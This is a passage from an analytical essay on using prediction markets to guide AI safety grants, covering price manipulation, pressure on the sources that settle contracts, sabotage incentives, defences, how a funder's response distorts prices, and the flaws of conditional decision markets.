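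Earlier studies found that the effects of manipulation faded quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi describe an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer in which the effect of large racetrack bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. However, Camerer cancelled his bets before the race, and wrong odds are easier to correct in racing than in many other markets. Races happen constantly, so bettors broadly agree on what the odds should be, and anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it the same afternoon. Election markets have some of the same advantages, with thousands of traders, a published date and new polls every few days.

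A contract on an AI catastrophe is much closer to the Manifold markets. AI was the most common topic in the experiment, with 103 of the 817 markets. The average market had 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi traded in it, more than twice the number in the Manifold market on the causes of an AGI disaster.

The real contracts might be even easier to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would settle after 2025, partly because prices in long-running markets may be easier to move. Their limit on the cost of each trade also excluded many prices close to zero, where contracts on catastrophes would trade. They made only one trade in each market, whereas an applicant could keep buying.

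On the other hand, an applicant may want to move the price by more than 5 points, and a jump from 2 to 10 cents could attract suspicion. A well-subsidised contract on break-ins by AI agents over the next three months would be more like an election market, because traders could compare the price with past incidents and would soon be paid for correcting a mistake.

### Pressure on the people who settle a contract

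On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile hit a wooded area about 500 metres from the nearest homes in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that nobody had been hurt. He didn't know that people had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket over whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the contract's rules, a missile that Israel had intercepted didn't count as a strike, even if it landed and did damage. Traders who had bought No therefore needed him to report that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen.

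Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, says that strangers first sent polite emails asking him to correct the story. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A trader offered another journalist a share of his winnings to persuade Fabian to change the report. A man calling himself Haim sent threats with deadlines, mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and said that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000.

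Fabian went to the police and didn't change the story. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report on the case, and the Post reviewed one of the threatening messages. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* reports that $23 million was at stake.

Contracts on AI incidents could put other people in Fabian's position. Millions of dollars in bets might depend on whether a scientist traces a pathogen to a laboratory, or whether a security analyst concludes that an AI agent broke into a hospital's network. Many such judgements are less clear-cut than whether a warhead exploded, so a small change of wording is easier to demand and to excuse.

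An exchange can reduce the danger by requiring several sources to agree. Suppose three organisations investigate an incident separately, and each has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure. A contract that relies on one of them has a 10% chance of settling wrongly, but requiring two of the three to agree lowers that to 2.8%. The sources have to be independent, though. An Indian news site had already quoted Fabian's report, so an exchange that counted both would have relied on the same journalist twice.

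Pressure and false evidence can also distort a price before a contract settles. Anyone who believed the fake screenshot had a reason to buy No immediately. A funder that sees a sharp fall in the price of a contract on an AI incident should check whether the supposed correction came from the named source.

### Betting on harm one can cause

In 2003, the Pentagon cancelled a planned prediction market on events in the Middle East after critics said terrorists could profit from it. Hanson, who helped design it, has since looked for people who bet on harm and then caused it. The closest case he describes in Hahn and Tetlock's book is that of Roger Duronio, who worked for the financial firm PaineWebber. In 2002, he spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the company's shares fell, then set off malicious code on about a thousand of its computers. He did $3 million of damage, but the share price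 didn't fall and he was soon caught.

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Market Sabotage is Rare* describes a 2010 case in which someone who had bet against a European company's shares poisoned its chief executive, who survived. Hanson concludes that successful sabotage is mostly limited to people who can trade with their own money, do the damage themselves and feel safe from detection. Prediction markets usually have less money at stake than stock markets, so he expects less sabotage in them, unless the event is much easier to cause than a fall in a large company's shares.

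A break-in by an AI agent may be one of those exceptions. A skilled hacker could buy Yes at 5 cents, use an agent to break into a poorly defended company and wait for someone to report it. With b at $10,000, he could make about $29,400, the same as the employee who secretly knew of a break-in. Near misses make good contracts, but they are also the easiest events to cause on purpose. One person could hardly cause a pandemic with a million deaths, and would be unlikely to get to enjoy the profit.

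Contracts on large totals are safer because a single hacker has little effect on whether AI-run attacks do more than $10 billion of damage in a year. But if a contract depends on whether there are at least 20 break-ins and the count has reached 19, one hacker could still decide the outcome. Payments that rise gradually with the total would therefore be better than one payment at a threshold.

### Defences

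Funders could use the average price over several weeks instead of the price on one day. Suppose traders reverse every push within a day, so an applicant has to push the price up again daily to keep the average high. With b at $10,000, holding the price near 10 cents for 30 days would cost her an expected $15,400. If the manipulation is worth $100,000 to her, it becomes unprofitable once b reaches about $65,000. If a single push were enough, b would have to reach about $1.95 million.

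Averaging reduces the effect of manipulation much less if nobody corrects the price. If an 8-point push faded as slowly as those in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, a 30-day average would still be roughly 6 points too high.

Alternatively, the funder could read the price at a random moment that nobody knows in advance. In Hahn and Tetlock's book, the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz similarly proposes a market that ends at a random time. A manipulator would have to keep accepting bets against her false price for as long as the market stayed open.

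Whether reading the price at a random moment is better than averaging it over a period depends on how long an applicant can hold the price up. Suppose the funder makes a grant if the reading is above 5%. If an applicant holds the price at 10 cents for a tenth of the period and it is 2 cents for the rest, a random reading gives her a 10% chance of success, while the average is 2.8% and she fails. If she can hold it at 10 cents for 40% of the period, a random reading gives her a 40% chance, but the average is 5.2% and she succeeds every time.

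Position limits can make manipulation harder to correct. With a limit of $850 per person, one applicant could move the price in the original example almost to 10 cents, but it would take about 19 traders at the limit to bring it back. Limits are also weak against organised supporters. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* describes a candidate for the US Congress whose website asked visitors to buy his shares on a play-money market. A campaign group could do the same with a few hundred followers.

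Limits are more useful against sabotage, provided they apply to the payout instead of the stake. A trader limited to spending $100 on 5-cent contracts could still make $1,900 by causing the event. Hanson suggests limiting employees' bets so that they always lose overall if things go wrong. An engineer who would lose $50,000 in pay and reputation if her company's model escaped could safely hold contracts that would pay her $30,000 if it did. This limit doesn't work for people outside the company who would lose nothing if the model escaped. For them, Hanson recommends ensuring that investigators can obtain trading records.

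A funder can also require applicants to disclose any trades that they, their staff or their main donors have made in relevant contracts, and to return the grant if they lied. Other traders could then allow for a known bias, as they did in the 2006 experiment. But disclosure won't reveal trades that a supporter makes through an anonymous account. Researchers with data on every trade in Intrade's presidential market couldn't identify the trader behind the bets on Romney.

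The averaging defence depends on traders who will reverse each push on the price. With b at $65,000, these traders would have to put about $105,000 into No contracts each day, or $3.1 million over the month, for a return of about 3.2%. Few people would accept that if the contract had a year to run and bonds paid 4%. A sponsor could set aside a reserve to pay them 4% interest on their positions, which would cost about $126,000 for the year. That is expensive for one $1 million grant, but the sponsor may never have to pay it, because an applicant who expects traders to reverse every push may not try.

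The sponsor shouldn't pay people just for returning a price to its old level, because some jumps come from traders who know something. If an employee of an AI company buys Yes after learning of a dangerous test result, a reserve that automatically sells Yes would push the price back down, hiding the warning, and lose the sponsor's money to her. People paid to correct prices should therefore trade partly with their own money, so that they lose some of it when they reverse a jump that turns out to be right.

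## How a funder's response changes the price

A price can mislead a funder even when nobody is manipulating the market. If traders expect a high price to attract funding, they price the risk that will remain after the funding is spent. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening if nobody pays for new defences and a 4% chance if a funder does. The funder announces that it will pay if the contract on the attack trades above 7 cents on a particular day.

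No price matches what the contract is worth once the funder has responded to that price. If the contract trades at 8 cents, the funder pays, so the contract is worth only 4 cents and buyers lose money. If it trades at 6 cents, the funder does nothing, so the contract is worth 10 cents and sellers lose money. Traders would have no price to settle on even if they knew the exact probabilities with and without funding.

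The rule also discourages people who know about the danger from revealing it. Suppose the contract trades at 5 cents because most traders think the risk is low, and a specialist learns that it is 10% without funding. If she buys until the price reaches 7 cents, the funder does nothing and her contracts are worth 10 cents each. If she buys until it reaches 8 cents, the funder makes a grant and they are worth only 4 cents. She therefore stops at 7 cents, and the funder never learns how serious the risk is. A trader who knows that the risk is lower than the price can sell freely, because her sales don't trigger a grant.

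Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, describe the same asymmetry in share prices. An investor with bad news about a company may decide not to sell its shares, because a lower price would prompt the managers to fix the problem. In another model they describe, an uninformed trader sells shares to push the price down. The managers mistake the lower price for bad news and cancel a good project, and the trader profits from the company's loss of value.

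Something similar could happen with the cyberattack contract. Suppose its price is 7.1 cents just before the decision, on Hanson's market maker with b at $10,000. A trader sells until the price is 6.9 cents, which stops the grant, then buys until it reaches 10 cents. She expects to make about $57 by blocking a grant that would have cut the chance of an attack by 6 percentage points.

### Funding by degrees

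A gradual response gives the contract a stable price. Suppose the chance of a grant rises evenly from 0 at a price of 4 cents to 1 at 10 cents. With prices in cents and risks in percentage points:

chance of a grant = (price − 4) / 6

price = unfunded risk − reduction × chance of a grant

The grant for cyber defences lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, so the price equals 10 − (price − 4). Solving this gives a price of 7 cents and a 50% chance of a grant. A loss-of-control accident that has an 8% chance without funding and a 6% chance with it is also priced at 7 cents. The table adds two more risks, on the assumption that all four events would do the same harm and all four grants cost the same.

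| Risk | Without a grant | With a grant | Price | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10% | 4% | 7.0¢ | 50% |
| Loss of control | 8% | 6% | 7.0¢ | 50% |
| Biological misuse | 12% | 3% | 7.2¢ | 53% |
| Financial crash | 8% | 7.5% | 7.7¢ | 62% |

The first two contracts have the same price, but without funding the cyberattack is the more likely of the two events, and money spent on preventing it achieves three times as much. The crash has the highest price, so the funder is most likely to pay for the grant that achieves least. Money spent on preventing biological misuse would remove 18 times as much risk.

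A calibration test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the funder faced many risks like the cyberattack, half would get a grant and about 7% of the events would happen, as the prices implied. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* points out that a price can forecast an outcome well without revealing what a decision-maker needs to know.

A funder's response has a large effect on the price only when the response itself is large. In the earlier example, where $1 million removed 0.5% of a 2% risk, the grant lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small a change to see in any price. The effect matters more when the commitment is large, like the $100 million that Sempere would release when a forecast reaches a set level, or when many funders follow the same price.

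### One price, two levels of danger

Economists have studied this problem mainly in companies and banks. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) gives the example of a board deciding whether to replace its chief executive. A middling share price could mean that the executive is adequate, or that he is bad and investors expect the board to replace him.

In the model, traders collectively know the company's true condition. The decision-maker sees only the share price and his own estimate of that condition, which can be wrong by up to a known amount. Intervening raises the company's value but costs him something, so he wants to intervene only if the company's condition is below a certain level. He makes the best decision he can after seeing the price, and traders anticipate that decision.

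The same reasoning applies if a grant would cut any serious risk by 6 percentage points and the funder wants to pay only when the unfunded risk is above 7%. If the funder always decides correctly, a price of 4 cents could mean a 4% risk that it will leave alone or a 10% risk that it is about to reduce. If its analysts' estimates are never wrong by more than 2 points and they estimate 9%, the true figure can't be 4%, so the funder knows the risk is 10% and pays. If the estimates could be wrong by 4 points, an estimate of 7% would fit either risk, and the funder couldn't tell whether to pay.

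The largest possible error therefore has to be less than half the effect of the grant, or 3 points here. With larger errors, no set of prices is consistent with the funder's decisions. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott interpret this as a breakdown in trading, where market makers refuse to quote prices because they would lose money.

Errors just below the limit can also lead the decision-maker to step in too often or too rarely. Suppose investors expect him to step in sometimes when a company is slightly too healthy to need it. This raises those companies' share prices to match those of companies that do need help. The two groups are now so similar that his own estimate can't always separate them, so he does step in too often, as investors expected. With debt instead of shares, he steps in too rarely.

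In Bond, Goldstein and Prescott's model, the market has perfect information, but the decision-maker still needs private information to tell whether a price reflects the danger or traders' expectations of the response to it. They therefore see private research and market prices as complements, so a funder that replaced its analysts with a market would find the market less useful.

The 3-point limit would be hard to meet for an AI catastrophe, because superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of that risk differed by almost 10 points in the 2022 tournament. If a grant removed only 1 point of risk, estimates would have to be accurate to within half a point, although confusing a 6.5% risk with a 7.5% one would also do less harm.

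Some evidence suggests that real prices behave this way. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and colleagues, which found that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price after they did unexpectedly poorly in a regulator's examination. Investors apparently expected the regulator to make the banks fix their problems. Other studies found that the price of a bank's debt was only weakly linked to the bank's riskiness when government support was more likely.

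### How strongly a funder can respond

*The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) gives a general test of whether prices can be informative when the decision-maker has no private information. Different evidence must still lead to different values for the asset after traders account for the decision-maker's response. For a funder, this means that two different levels of unfunded risk must never lead to the same price.

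The table shows what the contract would be worth under each of three ways the funder might respond, if the funder could work out the unfunded risk from the price.

| Unfunded risk | Remove half of any risk above 4% | Remove all of any risk above 4% | Remove 6 points if the risk is above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5¢ | 4¢ | 6¢ |
| 8% | 6¢ | 4¢ | 2¢ |
| 10% | 7¢ | 4¢ | 4¢ |
| 12% | 8¢ | 4¢ | 6¢ |

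Only the first policy passes the test, because under it each price corresponds to one level of risk. Under the second, every contract is worth 4 cents, so traders gain nothing by revealing what they know and the funder can't learn which risks need its money. Under the third, 6% and 12% risks have the same price. A policy that made the price fall steadily as the risk rose would also pass, provided the funder knew that a lower price meant a higher risk.

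Siemroth's main example resembles the second policy. A regulator wants to give a failing bank just enough cash to keep its chance of bankruptcy at 1%. The regulator offsets any bad news about the bank with more cash, so the news doesn't change the value of the bank's securities and traders have no reason to act on it.

The regulator in this example starts with no view about the bank. If she had even a vague view, she would respond cautiously to a low price, because noise traders might have caused it. Her response would then offset only part of the bad news, and traders could profit from the rest. Noise can therefore make prices more informative by preventing the decision-maker from reacting perfectly.

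The same problem can arise inside companies. Siemroth (2021), in *When can decision makers learn from financial market prices?*, shows that traders in some corporate prediction markets lose money by revealing what they know, and proposes a way to redesign these markets. For example, an employee might bet that a project will miss its deadline, which lowers the price of a contract that pays if the project finishes on time. If a manager sees the low price and adds staff so that the project finishes on time, the employee loses the bet.

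Even a response that passes the test can make research less profitable. Suppose that without funding, a risk is equally likely to be 4% or 10%, and a study would show which. If nobody will respond, the contract starts at 7 cents, and with b at $10,000, a trader who buys the study expects to make about $71 by trading on it. If the funder will remove half of the excess over 4%, the contract is worth either 4 or 7 cents, so it starts at 5.5 cents and she expects to make only about $22.

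Traders face another risk when the decision-maker has private information, because they can't fully predict what she will do. Siemroth finds that this risk usually makes prices less informative when her decisions have large effects. So prices might help a bank regulator decide where to send inspectors, but be less helpful in deciding whether to bail out a bank, where good information matters most. This is another reason for a funder to use prices mainly to decide what to investigate.

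### Committing to use prices less

Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, find that a government can gain by promising not to make full use of prices. In their model, the government helps weak companies and taxes strong ones, based on the share price and its own estimate of each company's health. The government's own estimate reduces traders' risk, because if they buy shares in a company that turns out to be weak, the government is likely to help it. With less to lose, they trade more on what they know. If the government relies more on the price, which can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the company, traders lose some of this protection and trade less.

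A funder could benefit from promising to give the market price less weight than would otherwise be best. Suppose its analysts' estimates have a typical error of 3 points, the market's have a typical error of 2 points, and the errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the price 69% of the weight and has a typical error of 1.66 points. If the funder instead promises to give the price only 60%, and traders respond by trading more aggressively, the market's error might fall to 1.6 points. The funder's error would then be 1.54 points.

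The promise is hard to keep because, once the price is that accurate, the best weight to give it is 78%. Traders who expect the funder to break its promise won't trade harder in the first place. Ignoring the price entirely would be even worse, since the funder would be left with its analysts' 3-point error however accurate the price became.

Promising to follow a fixed rule based only on the price has a different drawback. If every grant removed 6 points, the gradual rule described earlier would give each unfunded risk between 4% and 16% its own price. A funder that saw 7 cents could work out that the unfunded risk was 10%, but it would still have to leave the grant to chance, as promised. If it started paying whenever it inferred a risk above 7%, traders would expect this and the prices would no longer be consistent. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott prove that any such promise leads to unwanted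 decisions across a range of conditions at least as wide as the effect of intervening, which is 6 points here.

### Prices that coordinate other people

Even a funder that ignores prices can be affected by people who respond to them. Nechepurenko argues that a widely quoted price gives people a common reference point, and that they may change their behaviour because they expect others to respond to it. This argument applies even if nobody has promised to act on the price, so it is separate from the problem of a funder's own rule.

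The main example is Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024. The price of a Polymarket contract on Biden withdrawing from the election rose from about 19 cents before the debate to about 50 cents the next day. According to Nechepurenko, donors, journalists and party figures were then reacting to the price as well as to the debate. That is plausible, but because they had all seen the debate, we can't tell from this episode how much the price influenced them.

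A forecast can come true because people coordinate around it. Suppose several AI companies would pause risky research only if they expected their rivals to do the same, and a market sells a contract that pays $1 if they pause. If the price is below 30 cents, the companies assume nobody will stop, and the chance of a pause is 5%. If it is above 30 cents, they take the possibility seriously, and the chance is 60%. Prices of 5 and 60 cents would both be accurate, and a funder who saw one couldn't learn from it that the other was possible.

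A funder's response to a price can make the forecast wrong or waste money. If three foundations see a contract at 10 cents and each funds the same cyber defences, the first grant might cut the risk to 4% while the other two achieve little. A funder would need to know other donors' plans as well as the price.

Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when a price is easy to understand, people trust it, and a change in it lasts. The price of a Trump victory rose by about 11 cents after the debate and by about the same amount after the July assassination attempt. Four hours later, only 2 cents of the rise after the debate remained, while the rise after the assassination attempt had held. A proposed credibility index multiplies measures of how persistent, one-sided and widely spread the trading is. It is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt.

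These scores are rough because Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the trading was and judged its one-sidedness qualitatively. The index also gives higher scores to one-sided trading, which Nechepurenko acknowledges can be a sign of manipulation in a thin market. Nobody has tested whether donors or officials changed their plans more after the event with the higher score. The paper cites earlier research by Rothschild and Malhotra, which found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated.

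### Contracts that remove the funder's response

A funder could estimate how large a risk would be without its own response by sponsoring a contract that is void if the funder makes a new grant for that risk. The price would then be 10 cents for the cyberattack and 8 cents for the loss-of-control accident. Other donors' grants should not void the contract, because the funder needs to know how large the risk will be after everyone else has acted.

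Bond, Goldstein and Prescott suggest adding a contract that pays if the decision-maker steps in. In their model, this solves the problem however poor his own information is. When a risk contract costs 4 cents, a price near $1 on the contract that pays if the grant is made means the unfunded risk is 10%, and a price near zero means it is 4%. But their decision-maker already knows how much his action would achieve. In the gradual example, the grant contracts for the cyberattack and the accident would both cost 50 cents, so they wouldn't help tell the two risks apart.

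The funder can use all three prices together to estimate each risk if it makes the grant. The ordinary cyberattack contract costs 7 cents, the voidable one costs 10 cents, and the chance of a grant is 50%. Since 7 is halfway between 10 and 4, the estimated risk of a cyberattack with the grant is 4%. The same calculation gives 6% for the accident. But if the ordinary cyberattack contract were priced 1 cent too high, the estimate for a cyberattack would be 2 percentage points too high.

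Traders have little reason to correct the voidable contract's price if they expect a refund, as with the conditional contracts on the cause of a catastrophe. The funder may also have its own evidence. If it pays whenever its analysts find that a risk is unusually serious, the contract stays in force mainly when the risk is mild, so its price will be too low. Similar problems affect contracts conditional on particular grants.

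### Keeping the rule secret

A funder could instead keep its rule secret. This works if traders expect no response, because the cyberattack contract then trades at 10 cents. But traders will learn to expect one from the funder's past grants. Once they think there is a 50% chance of funding, the price returns to 7 cents, and the funder no longer knows how much of a response the price reflects. Any employee who knows the rule could also profit by trading on it.

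In these models, whether the funder should publish the analysts' estimates depends on how its actions affect the asset. Siemroth recommends publishing them before trading if the effects are very large, since that removes a major uncertainty for traders. If the actions mildly offset good and bad news, secrecy can be better. Bond and Goldstein also favour secrecy in their model of moderate intervention. Most AI safety grants probably resemble the milder case, because they remove only part of a risk.

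### Using the price as one input

The funder's analysts can estimate the unfunded risk and the effect of a grant before they look at the market. They can then correct the price for the response that traders expect:

unfunded risk = price + reduction × chance of a grant

This gives 10% for the cyberattack (7 + 6 × 0.5) and 8% for the accident (7 + 2 × 0.5). If the analysts had estimated 9% for the cyberattack, the market would give them a reason to raise their figure.

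The correction depends on what traders expect the funder to do, which may differ from what the funder plans. If traders put the chance of a grant for cyber defences at only 20%, a price of 7 cents implies an unfunded risk of 8.2%. The funder could ask traders what they expect or use a contract on whether it will make the grant, but an applicant who wants the risk to look serious would then have a reason to push up the price of that contract too.

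## Markets conditional on a grant

A funder can also ask traders about grants instead of risks. It opens a contract on whether each proposed project would succeed with its money, then pays for the project with the highest price. This is a decision market, which Hanson calls futarchy. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025), in which an AI safety start-up announced a trial of the idea, explains the method. For a grant, the steps would be:

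1. The funder lists the proposals it could pay for.
2. It chooses a measure of success that anyone can check later, such as whether an AI company adopts the project's safety test by the end of 2028.
3. An exchange opens one contract per proposal. The contract pays $1 if the project succeeds, but traders get their money back if the project doesn't receive the grant.
4. At a fixed time, the funder pays for the proposal with the highest price.
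5. The exchange cancels all trades on the other proposals, and settles the remaining contract when the result comes in.

If two proposals trade at 45 and 30 cents, the funder pays for the one at 45. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2014) published notes of a conversation with Hanson that give the example of an aid organisation choosing between projects, such as water purification, by how much traders expect each one to reduce deaths.

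These prices are estimates of each project's chance of success if it gets the grant. Some projects would have succeeded anyway, so the funder might add a second contract on each proposal that is void if the funder makes the grant. The difference between the two prices can be a badly wrong estimate of the grant's effect, even when both prices are accurate.

### Why a conditional price isn't an effect

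Suppose a funder pays for a private review of every proposal and makes a grant only if the review is good. Projects with good reviews succeed 60% of the time and those with bad reviews 20% of the time, whether or not they get the grant. Traders know this but can't see the reviews.

The contract that is void without a grant is worth 60 cents, because a grant means the review was good. The contract that is void with a grant is worth 20 cents. The grant therefore appears to add 40 percentage points to the chance of success, although its true effect is zero. Nobody can profit by correcting either price, and both would pass a calibration test. A funder ranking grants by this difference would put this useless grant above one that raised a project's chances from 30% to 45%.

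The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, makes this objection to decision markets in general. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Yet randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all. A conditional contract estimates P(success | grant), the chance of success given that a grant is made, but the funder needs P(success | do(grant)), the chance of success if it steps in and makes the grant. Dynomight credits *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, with an early general statement of the objection.

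The funder could solve the problem in the example by publishing its reviews before trading ends. Traders would then price both contracts on a well-reviewed project at 60 cents, and the funder would see that a grant would make no difference.

### Letting the prices decide

Dynomight argues that a funder can't avoid the problem just by promising to follow the prices, even if this keeps private opinion from affecting the choice. The argument uses an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser tosses only the coin with the higher price.

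If traders will learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, its contract is worth almost $1 even before they learn it. If B turns out to always land heads, its price rises, the organiser tosses it and the buyers win. Buyers lose nothing if it turns out to be the other kind, because its price collapses, the organiser won't toss it and they get their money back. Coin B therefore has a much higher price than coin A, even though everyone agrees that it is slightly less likely to land heads.

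Manifold user Bolton Bailey set up this market. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that the price of coin B soon reached about 90%. Another user opened related markets to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the early prices in this example are biased, but points out that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone then uses that information to make a decision. In Bailey's market, the truth about coin B came out a day before the close, and even Dynomight agreed that the closing prices were right. A funder that read only the closing prices would have chosen the better coin.

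Dynomight has a harder example, in which the market might close before or after the truth comes out, with equal chances. If it closes first, a contract on coin B is worth 59 cents. If the truth comes out first, the contract has a 59% chance of paying $1 and a 41% chance of a refund. So, in dollars:

price = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × price)

The solution is about 74 cents. Choosing coin B at that price lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same reasoning can lead to a much worse choice. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents. If the market closed early, coin B would be chosen over a coin that was 15 percentage points more likely to land heads.

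For a funder, coin A could be a dependable project with a known method, and coin B could be a project built on an idea that will soon prove either right or useless. Conditional prices can favour the speculative project simply because traders expect a refund if the idea proves useless.

Hanson's remedy is to leave no time for news to arrive between the price and the decision. The funder should announce when it will decide just beforehand, and let people who know its private information trade. If it isn't sure when it will decide, it can open a new market before each possible date and include waiting as an option. *Decision Selection Bias*, also by Hanson, plots possible relationships between the values of two options and concludes that the bias would rarely be large enough to reverse a choice.

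This is a good answer for a funder that lets the prices decide. It helps less if the funder treats prices as advice, because its staff will also use their own judgement and traders will price the contracts with that in mind. But thin markets and manipulation are both strong reasons to treat prices only as advice. Dynomight still wants people to run more conditional markets, provided they read the results as sceptically as they would read observational statistics.

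The prices of rejected options deserve particular scepticism. A commenter on Dynomight's post imagines a contract on whether amputating a leg would cure a patient's cancer, where amputation is the best treatment only if scans show certain results. While amputation looks unlikely, traders can bid the price up with little risk because they will probably get a refund. The commenter thinks they would stop before amputation came close to being chosen, so the market might still identify the best treatment while giving misleading prices for the others.

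Manifold users have also tested whether decision markets make good choices. In one trial, they used conditional markets to choose moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors. They won 4–3 against an opponent who had chosen every move before the markets opened. A player choosing at random would win half of such matches, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the method works.

### Traders who gain by steering the choice

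Even if no news arrives, an informed trader can profit by getting the wrong project funded. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that a trader can always benefit from exaggerating when an automated market maker handles the trades and the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest predicted chance of success. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), even a fully informed trader who doesn't care which option wins may gain by causing a worse one to be chosen.

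Suppose project A trades at 60 cents, which matches its true chance of success. Project B trades at 20 cents, but a specialist knows that its true chance is 50%. She is the last person to trade, and the market uses Hanson's market maker with the liquidity parameter b set to $10,000.

| What she does | Project funded | True chance of success | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises B to 50 cents, its correct price | A | 60% | $0 |
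| Raises B to 61 cents | B | 50% | $1,983 |
| Raises B to 50 cents and lowers A to 49 cents | B | 50% | $2,231 |

If the trader is honest, the funder chooses A and the exchange refunds her trades on B, so she earns nothing from her knowledge. If she makes B look better than A, the funder chooses B and her contracts on B stand. Lowering the price of A is even more profitable, because the exchange refunds her trades on A once the funder chooses B. She has no interest in either project and only wants to profit from noticing that B was underpriced.

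Changing the payouts can't solve this if the exchange always cancels bets on a project whose closing price is too low. Dynomight proves a general version of this. Suppose two traders agree that a project has a 50% chance of closing above the required price, and a 60% chance of success if it does. If it closes below that price, one trader thinks it would have a 50% chance of success and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates of success are 55% and 35%, but both would pay the same amount for the contract, because the exchange cancels their bets in the cases where they disagree.

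### Giving every project some chance

Yiling Chen and colleagues found a way to restore honest incentives, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapted it for ordinary contracts. The funder gives every option some chance of being chosen, however low its price, but can still give the best option by far the largest chance. If an option has a probability φ of being chosen, a winning contract on it pays 1/φ dollars instead of $1. Traders get no refund if the funder chooses another option.

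Suppose the funder gives A a 95% chance and B a 5% chance. A contract on B now pays $20 if the funder draws B and the project succeeds. If B's true chance of success is 50%, the contract is worth

0.05 × 0.50 × $20 = $0.50

The chance of being drawn cancels out, so the contract is worth 50 cents however likely the funder is to choose B. The specialist expects to make $2,231 by raising B to its correct price. If she raised it to 61 cents, she would expect to make only $1,983, and she would now expect to lose $243 by lowering A to 49 cents. Traders don't need to know the exact odds of the draw, as long as they trust that every project has a chance.

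Under this method, the funder sometimes has to support a project it believes is worse, which in this example lowers the average chance of success by half a percentage point. It also has to be able to cover large payouts. To correct the price of B, the specialist pays about $4,700. She loses all of it 97.5% of the time and otherwise receives about $277,000. The funder could support the worse project less often by giving B a smaller chance of being drawn, but the payout would then be larger, reaching almost $1.4 million if the chance were 1%. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that would move the payout risk to a third party, but this wouldn't make the gamble any more attractive to a cautious specialist.

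Randomising does much less harm when two projects are almost equally good. If they have a 60% and a 58% chance of success, choosing by coin toss instead of funding the better one lowers the chance of success by one percentage point on average, and payouts only have to double. Many funders have more good applications than they can fund, so a lottery among those near the cut-off seems the most practical form of the method.

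*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that planned to use a decision market for a similar problem. DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to know which social science findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. It had about 3,000 publications to assess, but could pay for only about 100 replications with newly collected data and 150 with existing data. The simplest rule would give every study a 5% chance of replication and multiply payouts on the chosen studies by 20. Replicating a randomly chosen study still teaches researchers something, but an AI safety funder that chooses projects at random may get very little for its money if it draws a weak one. Trading was also thin in the project's first round, when 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six trades per claim.

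Hanson suggests a cheaper kind of randomisation, in which the funder rejects at random about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. This avoids paying for bad projects. But a commenter asked whether the contracts would also have to be conditional on the random draw, and the private reviews example suggests they would.

Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive, half of them get good reviews, and the funder randomly rejects 25 of those 500. The projects without a grant then consist of 25 that succeed 60% of the time and 500 that succeed 20% of the time. An ordinary contract that is void if the funder makes the grant rises only from 20 to about 22 cents, so the grant still appears to have a large effect. A contract that is void unless the proposal is randomly rejected would be worth 60 cents and show the true effect of zero. But it would be void 97.5% of the time, so it would need much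 larger payouts to attract any research.

### Scoring traders on a private review

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose a way to reward honest traders without randomising the funding decision. The funder obtains its own evidence about each project and keeps it secret. Traders predict what that evidence will show, and the funder pays them for accuracy as soon as trading ends. Since their pay doesn't depend on which project gets the money, they gain nothing by influencing the choice, and the funder can always pick the best one.

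For example, the funder could commission a private review and open a contract on whether it will be favourable. In their simulations, Wang and Pfeiffer use evidence that is favourable two-thirds of the time for an option that would succeed and one-third of the time for one that would fail. If reviews are this reliable, then

chance of success = 3 × price − 1

with the price in dollars. A price of 55 cents implies a 65% chance of success. Prices can vary only between about 33 and 67 cents, so an error of one cent changes the estimate by three percentage points. In the simulations, software agents trained this way chose between two options almost as well as a statistical model that had all their information.

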